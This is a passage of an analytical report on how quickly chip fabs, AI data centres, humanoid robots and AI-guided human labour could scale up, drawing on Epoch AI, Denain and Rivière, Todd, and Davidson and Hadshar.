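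VerWey attributes part of the American delay to environmental and other permits. His data can't show how much, because he counts from the start of construction, when a company already has many of its permits. Others, such as those for special gases and chemicals, can still delay a plant after construction starts. Only 22 American projects are from the last decade, so a few troubled ones could change the average a lot. The averages also leave out extensions to existing fabs, which companies such as Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC often prefer.

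Building a fab takes three stages. Builders first put up the shell, which must be on ground with little vibration. It contains the clean rooms and the pipes, tanks and power supplies that serve them. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and an advanced one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The shell accounts for 20 to 40% of the capital cost, and most of the rest is spent on machines.

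Technicians then install and adjust those machines. The most complicated are the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to a company figure that VerWey cites. Chip makers order these machines a year or more ahead, so in a well-planned project most of the wait overlaps with construction. If a chip maker orders late, or if every chip maker orders at once, the wait for machines determines when the plant is finished, and faster construction doesn't help. The clean room must be ready before installation starts, because dust would ruin the machines.

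The last stage is to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of one chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If a new fab has one fatal defect per square centimetre, 37% of its 1 cm² chips will work. Cutting defects to a tenth of that raises the yield to 90%. A large AI chip covers about 8 cm², so only 45% would work at the lower defect level and almost none at the higher one. A fab can therefore sell small chips long before it can profitably make large ones.

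Engineers find defects by running wafers, changing a step and running more. An advanced wafer goes through around a thousand steps and takes about three months to finish. Engineers get some answers sooner from test patterns and shortened runs, but a change in one step can cause a fault that shows only at the end. Four full rounds, one after another, would take about a year. An AI better at tracing defects might need fewer rounds, but each would still take as long as the machines took to process the wafer.

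At TSMC's site in Arizona, these stages took more than three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, about twice the Taiwanese average, even though TSMC knows the process better than any other company. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020, began building in the spring of 2021 and moved in the first machines in December 2022. It planned to start production in 2024, but in July 2023 it postponed that to 2025, saying that it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the machines, and it brought technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began at the end of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date. The machines began to arrive 20 months after construction started, so more than half of the time went on installing them and getting the process to work.

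TSMC says yields at its first Arizona plant match those in Taiwan. It had been making the same generation of chips in Taiwan for about two years, so the Arizona engineers could copy a process that worked. A company developing its own process would probably have needed longer. The second plant on the site isn't much quicker. In early 2026, TSMC planned to install the plant's machines that year and start volume production in the second half of 2027, nearly five years after announcing the plant.

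Other American projects are further behind, although not always for physical reasons. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, Intel postponed its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Samsung delayed its Texas plant to 2025 because it hadn't received subsidies. Both companies later postponed their plants again, Intel to 2030 or beyond. Intel was short of money, and Samsung had few customers for its plant. An actor with unlimited demand and funding wouldn't have these problems, so the averages for American fabs probably overstate how long it would need.

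Refitting also saves less time for chips than for cars, because so much of the work involves the machines. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant fab upgrade takes about two years, roughly the average for building a new one. Access to inputs also limits where fabs can go. Many of the chemicals and gases come from a few countries, and VerWey thinks the United States would need new mines and refineries to make many of them itself. He recommends relying on allies and stockpiles, though some materials have a short shelf life.

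### AI data centres

An AI data centre is mostly a hall full of computers, with cooling equipment and a power supply around it. Builders often describe its size by its IT power, the power that the computers alone can draw. Epoch AI usually assumes that the whole site needs about 1.4 times as much. The building is simple compared with a chip plant, so a company can build one quickly if it can get chips and power.

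The best-known fast case is Colossus, which Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX) set up in Memphis, Tennessee. Work began on 24 April 2024 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were online by 2 September, drawing about 139 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The project took a little over four months, but xAI refitted a former Electrolux appliance factory rather than building a new hall.

The electricity took much longer than the computers. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that utilities had told xAI it would take years to supply its first cluster. The company instead brought in mobile gas generators, the first of which arrived in June 2024, and large Tesla batteries. The existing substation next to the site supplied only 8 MW, according to the city's utility, MLGW (*xAI Update*, 2025). That was about 6% of what the computers alone could draw.

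Connecting a large customer to the grid takes several steps, which have to happen in order. The utility studies how the new load would affect the local, regional and national networks. It then orders or builds a substation and, if necessary, strengthens the transmission lines. xAI paid for this work in Memphis. Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies Memphis, approved the power in November 2024. It required xAI to plan how it would cut its use when demand peaked. Fortune's *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (2025) reports that the city utility was still working on the first 150 MW request in January 2025. The site got its full 150 MW on 1 May 2025, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over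 Next Two Months* (2025). By then the first chips had been running for eight months.

A second 150 MW needed another substation, which satellite images showed connected to the building only in February 2026. The first half of the grid power therefore arrived after about 12 months and the rest after 22. Without the generators, Colossus would have opened in the spring of 2025, after a year instead of four months.

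xAI used the same approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2, also in Memphis. The table compares both sites with Abilene in Texas, which Oracle and the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, using dates from Epoch AI, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Site | Already there | Work began | First large block of computers | Later size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | empty factory, 8 MW from the grid | April 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | 340 MW after 15 months |
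| Colossus 2 | large recent building, old power-plant site nearby | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |
| Abilene | 200 MW substation, no halls | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

Epoch AI estimates these dates and sizes from satellite images, permits and company statements. It thinks about four in five of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). In November 2026, that ranking put the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first at 1,037 MW, just ahead of Colossus 2.

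At Colossus 2, power equipment was again the last thing to be ready. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site took six months to reach 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for rivals. That fits the timing of the cooling equipment, which was on site in early September 2025, six months after land clearing began. But the gas turbines weren't fully connected until October, when Epoch AI thinks the computers started running.

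Those turbines stand across the state border in Mississippi, on the site of a former power station that still had its high-voltage lines. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen the location to get approval sooner. By mid-May 2026 Cleanview counted about 59 turbines there with a capacity of 1.3 GW, while the data centre had no grid power. Mississippi regulators treat the turbines as mobile because they sit on trailers, which exempts them from permits for up to a year. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April and asked a court in May to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. By then it had permission for 41 permanent generators but had installed none. An actor that copied this approach could lose its power supply if a court ruled against it.

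Gigawatt sites more often take two years or longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. In April 2026, almost 14 months after work began, Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power, which would put the whole site at about 0.7 GW. By mid-June the site was well past 1 GW, so it took about 14 to 15 months to reach 1 GW.

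Abilene was delayed by more. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW in July 2026. In April 2026, after Oracle revealed that only 200 MW was running, Epoch AI moved the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. It now estimates that the site passed 1 GW around the start of November, 29 months after the land clearing.

Abilene also shows that power isn't always what delays a data centre. A substation from 2022, enlarged in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. Crusoe started on their structure in September 2024, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says thousands of people worked around the clock to have them running 12 months later. Epoch AI thinks only one was fully running by then and the other followed in December 2025. The first shell was complete in December 2024, so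 installing the power and cooling equipment, computers and network took another nine months. Oracle began delivering the computers in June 2025, three months before the building was fully running.

The fourth building had a roof in September 2025 and probably started operating in May 2026. That eight-month gap is longer than the 150 days Epoch AI normally allows. The site's own 360 MW gas plant was ready in January, so the wait was probably for equipment inside the building and for testing. Fit-out limited the schedule at Abilene only because someone had built a substation two years before the data centre and because Crusoe had ordered its first turbines in December 2024, nine months before it needed them. Without the substation, the first two buildings would probably have stood idle until other power arrived.

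Even a company that generates its own power needs transformers, which convert electricity from one voltage to another, and switchgear, which controls circuits and isolates faults. Manufacturers make the largest transformers to order, and buyers can wait years for them. Giga Energy's *Data center construction guide* attributes the three-year timelines of very large projects to such delays, and claims that the company's own prefabricated equipment can cut the time to between six and eight months. Giga Energy sells that equipment, so its figures are advertising, but making transformers in advance does keep the wait for them from delaying construction, just as the Liberty yards saved time by welding sections before laying the keel.

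One buyer can get chips more easily than the whole industry can. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about six months to get up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years to build one costing $10–30 billion. Abilene, at about $31 billion, fits the last range. Colossus 2 cost more and took just over a year. But if several companies want a gigawatt at once, the wait also includes the time to build fabs to make the chips.

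The supply of skilled workers limits how many sites can be built at once. The workforce at Abilene passed 5,000, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* scales that up to about 417,000 people for 100 GW, though it notes that a larger programme would be more efficient. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and most of them already have other work. Electricians take years to train, unlike car plant operators, so a company can't train them while it builds.

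xAI's speed also depended on equipment that few others could have had at the same time. Its turbine orders made up 67% of the order book of its main rental supplier, Solaris, according to Cleanview. A second company trying the same thing that year would have found far fewer turbines for rent and would have had to order new ones or wait for the grid, which can take more than five years in parts of the eastern United States. Old factories with live substations are scarce as well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* expects the project's site at Lordstown, Ohio, to draw its power from a substation that already served a Foxconn plant there, but the town has since banned any further data centres.

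## Robots: present output and limits on growth

A well-funded builder in China could probably open a humanoid factory within a year. The output of such factories would depend mostly on their suppliers, but also on whether robots can do enough useful work for anyone to order millions of them.

### What factories make now

Denain and Rivière estimate current output for five kinds of robot:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
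|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Arms are the most mature category, and newer data support the slow trend. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029, which implies a doubling time of a little over nine years. But the world already makes about 35 times as many arms as humanoids, so an actor that could use fixed arms for its work would start about five doublings ahead of one that needed humanoids.

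Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, because customers buy quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have also undercut Boston Dynamics, an American pioneer, by more than 90%, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600.

The growth trend in humanoid robots is a poor guide to how fast production could scale up. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, a market that may fill up long before anyone needs millions. If output kept doubling every six months or so, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their other projections. They still don't dismiss the trend, because manufacturers have barely started to automate humanoid production and could do so if the robots became more useful.

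### Humanoid shipments in 2026

So far, growth has hardly slowed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 2025 total as Denain and Rivière, and its *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and implies a doubling time of about seven months. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecast growth of up to 94% in China, which makes nearly all humanoids.

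Other counts differ widely. CGTN (2026) reports one by the market research firm IDC, and Ngo (2026) reports one by its competitor Omdia in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives the robotics federation's count. For 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a count by Smart Analytics Global, and Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives one by a Chinese industry committee.

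| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | – |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – |
| Robotics federation | 7,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Chinese committee | – | over 40,000 (China only) |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) reports that Unitree, which makes two-legged robots, objects to its rival AgiBot counting wheeled robots with a human-like upper body. The federation counts wheeled robots but leaves out consumer and military ones. The committee's figure is about twice the others, and I know of no explanation for it. A factor-of-two error in the starting point shifts an estimated ramp by only one doubling, or about seven months at the current pace.

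Manufacturers' plans are a worse guide to output than these counts. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot expected in July to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,000 in the first nine months. Tesla told investors in July that it was still installing its first production lines for its Optimus humanoid. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made". Figure, an American humanoid maker, says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. One an hour around the clock would be about 8,800 a year, but Figure had delivered only a little over 350 of the model when it made the claim.

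Most humanoid robots are not yet used for work that would justify making millions of them. In the first half of 2026, 33.6% went to entertainment and 27% to research or to generating data for training other robots, according to Xataka. Another 19% guided visitors or served customers. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, together fewer than 4,000 robots worldwide. ITHome reports that robots serving the public in places like theme parks and shops accounted for most of the third-quarter growth, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" may well include many of the robots that Counterpoint classifies as entertainers and guides.

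### Factories for ten million humanoids

To estimate how much factory space a large ramp would need, Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility. Agility's target is 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach only 60% of that, or 6,000, which gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot. Ten million humanoids a year would therefore need

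10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At 2,000 builders per plant, that means 40,000 construction workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that another 40,000 to 120,000 people would run the plants.

RoboFab gives only weak support for these numbers. It currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, 12 to 40 times fewer than the assumed density implies for a plant its size. Agility plans to employ 500 people there. If staffing grew in proportion to floor space, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a larger workforce than staffing at car plants does, but expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. That expectation is reasonable, and the figure for car plants makes the floor space estimate more credible. But the number of workers could easily be several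 times their estimate.

Even 20 finished plants would produce nothing without parts, most of which come from other companies' factories.

### Component ceilings

Denain and Rivière calculate a ceiling for each part by asking how many robots the world could build if every unit of that part went to robots:

ceiling = world output per year / number needed per robot

The part with the lowest ceiling limits production. For humanoids that part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's speed into torque at a joint. The humanoid in their parts list has six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, so the ceiling is

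3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, would also limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year, since 2 million are made each year and each robot uses four. Strain wave gears are more compact and fit wrists and fingers. The world makes about 12 million a year, which is estimated to be enough for at most a million humanoids, implying 12 gears per robot.

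| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders (joint position sensors) | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million each | – |
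| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Supplies of cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are far from limiting robot production. A million humanoids, for example, would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes in a year.

These ceilings don't account for other customers' demand for the parts, which makes them too high, but scarce public data on output may make them too low. CSET's *Federal Register Document Citation*, a filing by the Georgetown centre in a US government docket, argues that estimating demand for robot parts is "nearly impossible" without a standard parts list or good supply data. The 500,000 figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

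The table also treats humanoids and quadrupeds separately, although they share suppliers. The quadruped ceiling implies four planetary reducers per robot. Denain and Rivière project that on current trends the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year by the end of 2027. Together these would need (200,000 × 6) + (500,000 × 4) = 3.2 million planetary reducers, slightly more than the world makes now. Suppliers would therefore have to expand even without a demand shock.

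Dexterous hands would lower the ceiling. The robot in the parts list has simple hands, but Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the units that move a joint) in each hand. Denain and Rivière think that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. Their basic humanoid has 22, so tripling adds 44. If all 44 were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of these gears instead of 12, and the ceiling would fall to about 214,000 humanoids a year. If each of the 100 hand actuators needed its own strain wave gear, the ceiling would be about 107,000. Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so suppliers might not be able to make them on their existing machines.

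Manufacturers may be able to avoid some of this by building simpler robots. Moving boxes in a warehouse doesn't require fingers, and software can partly make up for crude hands. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tasks meant to be beyond such hardware says he had assumed that inserting a key would require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence did it using only cameras.

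Reducers should also be easier to scale up than chips, because makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Many Chinese suppliers accept low margins, and they can change designs quickly because they are close to the robot makers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing expansion plans. Under a demand shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible by 2030. Over three years, that would mean output multiplying by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, and the upper end is faster than American fighter production grew in the Second World War.

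Current plans fall far short of 10 million robots a year. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most critical parts are still in the early stages of preparing for large-scale production. Figure claims in *BotQ*, an account of its factory, that its suppliers can scale to 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, over four years, which is large for one company.

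### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, creating almost unlimited demand. They then ask what yearly rate of production the world could reach by the end of 2030. Applying the growth rates of past demand shocks gives 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million quadrupeds. Their estimates are lower once they allow for factories and parts:

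| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual luck or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Companies making humanoids and quadrupeds would effectively have closer to two years than three to produce robots, because they would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts. Drone makers can respond sooner.

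Humanoids and quadrupeds both use planetary reducers, which makes it hard to reach the top of both plausible ranges at once. Building 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds a year would take 62 million reducers, about 21 times current output. Reaching the top of both ranges would take 120 million, or 40 times current output, which is more than the 30-fold increase that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. An actor that wanted 10 million humanoids might have to build fewer quadrupeds or design them to use other gears.

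The figures are also annual rates at the end of 2030, so the number of robots in use by then would be smaller. If humanoid output stayed at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then grew by a constant percentage to reach 5 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would have built about 3 million humanoids from 2028 through 2030. If output reached 10 million a year, they would have built about 5 million, roughly as many as the industrial robots now in the world's factories.

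These figures are all global. According to WAM, Chinese companies shipped about 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, so an actor elsewhere would have to buy from China or build up much of the supply chain itself. A US developer with the best AI might therefore be at a disadvantage in hardware.

Forecasts that don't assume a shock are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China, excluding robots that companies make for their own use. Bank of America's forecast is the highest, at 1.2 million. TrendForce's underestimate in 2026 suggests that such forecasts can be too low, but even 1.2 million is below the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a shock.

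The scenario assumes that robots are already good enough to create the demand, and that after the shock, ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion without robots helping to build more robots. Relaxing either of the last two assumptions, human management or no robot labor, would presumably make the expansion faster. The assumption about robots' current abilities matters more in the near term.

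### What robots could do in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks and reviewed its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle unfamiliar objects and places.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
| In pilot use | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
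| Works in the lab | sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did best where a small error does no harm or where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A delivery robot can be ten centimetres off course without trouble, but a robot hand reaching for a glass can't. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks varied warehouse items at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable. No robot had assembled a piece of flat-pack furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot placed the planks and a person drove the screws.

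Robots' slowness is a smaller problem, because they could work longer hours than people. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. If it could keep that up for 20 hours a day, it would do about 60% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift.

Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing the one job it had trained for. AgiBot's first factory workstation took about four months to go live, but copies of it took only one or two weeks each. A million robots could therefore start work quickly if they all did the same job, but would need an enormous amount of setup if they did different ones.

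Robotics shows signs of faster progress. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, although Rivière and Denain cite no independent test. Physical Intelligence's robots needed less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the hard tasks described in Scientific American, but they succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks.

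A lead in general AI doesn't yet remove this obstacle. Anthropic, the AI company, tested whether general AI models like its own could supervise a vision-language-action model, a specialised system that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The pair did worse than the specialised system alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest general models helped on tasks that the specialised system couldn't do alone. This suggests that better general AI will make robots more useful, but not necessarily good enough by the end of 2027.

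The third assumption did not hold in 2026. If robots become good enough a year later than the scenario supposes, manufacturers will start a year later but from a larger base, as long as demand for robot entertainers and guides keeps growing. An actor that mainly needs drones or delivery vehicles depends much less on better robots, because navigation already works.

### A billion humanoids a year

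Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a much higher number. He also imagines robots that can truly replace people in many physical jobs, and expects that they would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run. Demand could then reach about a billion robots a year. To estimate supply, he measures the car industry by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at about 1,500 kg each:

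90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If the industry could convert half of its capacity by weight to robots, it would make

0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million humanoids a year

which he rounds to a billion, "perhaps in under five years". From the third-quarter rate of about 64,000 a year, reaching a billion in five years would take almost 14 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. Humanoid output is now doubling about every seven months, from a tiny base.

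Todd's figure of one billion is 100 to 200 times the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, partly because he allows five years and they allow three. Their range implies that humanoid output roughly triples each year after the shock. Two more years of tripling would bring it to 45 to 90 million, and Todd's figure would still be 11 to 22 times as high.

Most of the remaining gap comes from measuring car plants by weight instead of floor space. By weight, half the material in one car is enough for about nine humanoids. By floor space, Denain and Rivière's density means a car plant would make slightly less than one humanoid for each car it used to make, so the whole car industry would make about 80 million humanoids a year. The true figure could be in between, since a humanoid is much smaller than a car and Denain and Rivière's density is a guess. But weight is a poor measure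 of assembly work, because each joint, cable and test takes space and time, and a humanoid has far more precision joints than a car.

Reducers are an even bigger difficulty for Todd's estimate. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. Car suppliers cut gears in huge numbers, so some could presumably learn to make reducers, but Todd doesn't estimate how long that would take. He warns that some input, such as a type of sensor, might become the bottleneck. One reader of his newsletter replied that suppliers, precision assembly and calibration would limit growth, rather than factories, and that scaling up would take 20 years. The reader's claim that such machines are still "hand-made" looks out of date now that companies ship tens of thousands a year, but the point about suppliers fits Denain and Rivière's analysis.

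Todd also gives a much slower fallback scenario, in which carmakers don't convert their plants and output only doubles each year. Going from 10,000 humanoids to a billion would then take about 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests, which would cut the 17 years to between two and nine. He doesn't say which steps would speed up, or how the AI would get billions of gears cut sooner.

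## AI directing human workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI-directed human labour, which needs no new robots. People would still do the physical work, while AI would plan it, instruct them and coordinate them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold.

Each worker could wear something as simple as a phone with a camera and microphone. An AI system could then watch the work and correct mistakes as they happen. It could also use the recordings to find where a factory wastes time, and change many teams' plans at once when something goes wrong on a large project. Davidson and Hadshar think this could in principle spread quite quickly because it needs only better AI, although they expect regulation and limits on how fast people can adapt to slow it down. They also acknowledge that raising output this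 way might reduce workers' freedom.

They reach their estimate by multiplying three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

They round this to about 10 and stress that the figures are uncertain. The gain would happen only once. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings, so it would save about 27 months if output were otherwise doubling every 8 months and the existing factories could handle the extra work. A twofold rise would save only 8 months.

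### Better workers

The factor of 2 for better workers comes from studies of people doing the same job. For a group of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output was about a fifth of the average, so a worker three standard deviations above the average would produce about 1.6 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar get 1.9 from another study. If output follows a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average. Their estimate therefore depends on AI being able to raise an average worker to the level of the best in several hundred.

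Exceptional workers outperform average ones by more in complex jobs. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimates that, excluding sales, the standard deviation of output is about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. Workers three standard deviations above the average would produce about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 times as much as the average worker, respectively. Exceptional workers therefore produce roughly twice as much as average ones, but better instructions may not close the gap, because some of it comes from dexterity, stamina and motivation.

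*It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023) analysed 2.6 million records of 540 people unpacking deliveries in a warehouse for a large British retailer. Differences between workers explained only 12% of the variation in speed, while differences between products explained more than half. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive with easy products as with difficult ones. With products of average difficulty, a worker at the 90th percentile was 1.9 times as productive as one at the 10th, and probably only about 1.4 times (the square root of 1.9) as productive as a typical worker.

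An AI manager might gain something by matching workers to the products they unpack, since Sheveleva and colleagues found signs that some workers are better with particular items. It couldn't gain much by handing out easier products, because somebody would still have to unpack the difficult ones.

Trials of guidance for physical tasks test the idea more directly, though mostly on beginners. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) found that people succeeded on 70% of first attempts with AI guidance, compared with 29% using paper instructions and 20% with no help. After one guided attempt, people succeeded 67% of the time without help and took 105 seconds, compared with 187 seconds under guidance. Practice explains some of that difference, but following instructions also takes time, and people who already know a job may work faster without them.

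Welding is a more realistic example, and it matters for production ramps. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet and attached a tracker to the torch. While a beginner welded, the headset showed whether the torch's distance, angle and speed were right. Twenty-four novices trained with both the headset and instructional videos, in different orders. During the first session, those who started with the headset improved more than two and a half times as fast as those who started with the videos. They also did better in a test without guidance straight afterwards.

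The trial compared the headset with videos, so it doesn't show whether the headset is as good as a human instructor. Xu and colleagues also scored the movement of the torch rather than the strength of the weld. Nine of the novices said the red warning signals made them anxious. The headset only compared the torch's position with ranges that experts had set, which is much simpler than the advice Davidson and Hadshar imagine. Designing it still took a 26-month collaboration with a welding school. A more capable AI might prepare such lessons faster, which would help most in trades that are short of instructors.

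Other trials found benefits in small groups. In *TanCRAFT* (2026), 20 people made fewer mistakes and had the shortest average assembly time when an AI system warned them before they put a piece in the wrong place. In *Generative Tutorial* (2026), 24 people did better work when they were shown AI-generated pictures and videos of the next step. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) had only eight participants and could not identify the best kind of guidance for production. By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 153 participants, found that AI help gave novices no significant gain in hands-on laboratory work.

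None of these trials measured output on a production line, so the best evidence on working speed comes from offices. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study in which AI help raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15% on average and by up to 30% for the less experienced, but barely helped the most skilled. Current AI is better and would probably help more. Still, this pattern suggests that an actor staffing new plants with beginners would gain much more than one with experienced crews. A twofold gain across a whole workforce is still a guess.

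### Better-run firms

The largest factor, 3, is for better planning and organisation. Davidson and Hadshar based it on studies of how much productivity differs between firms. By their calculation, a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They used two standard deviations here instead of three because AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve things like the quality of a firm's equipment.

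Even so, differences between firms are a poor measure of what better management could add. Most of these studies measure output by its value, so a plant that sells the same motor at twice the price, perhaps because its brand is better known, looks twice as productive. Firms in the same industry also make different products. If the measure is output per worker, a plant with newer machines looks better managed than it is, and a rival would have to buy similar machines to get the same advantage.

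In studies that try to account for differences in equipment and materials, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in a typical American manufacturing industry is still about 2.9 times as productive as one at the 10th. By the same square-root approximation used for the warehouse, raising a typical plant to the 90th percentile would multiply its output by about 1.7, the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

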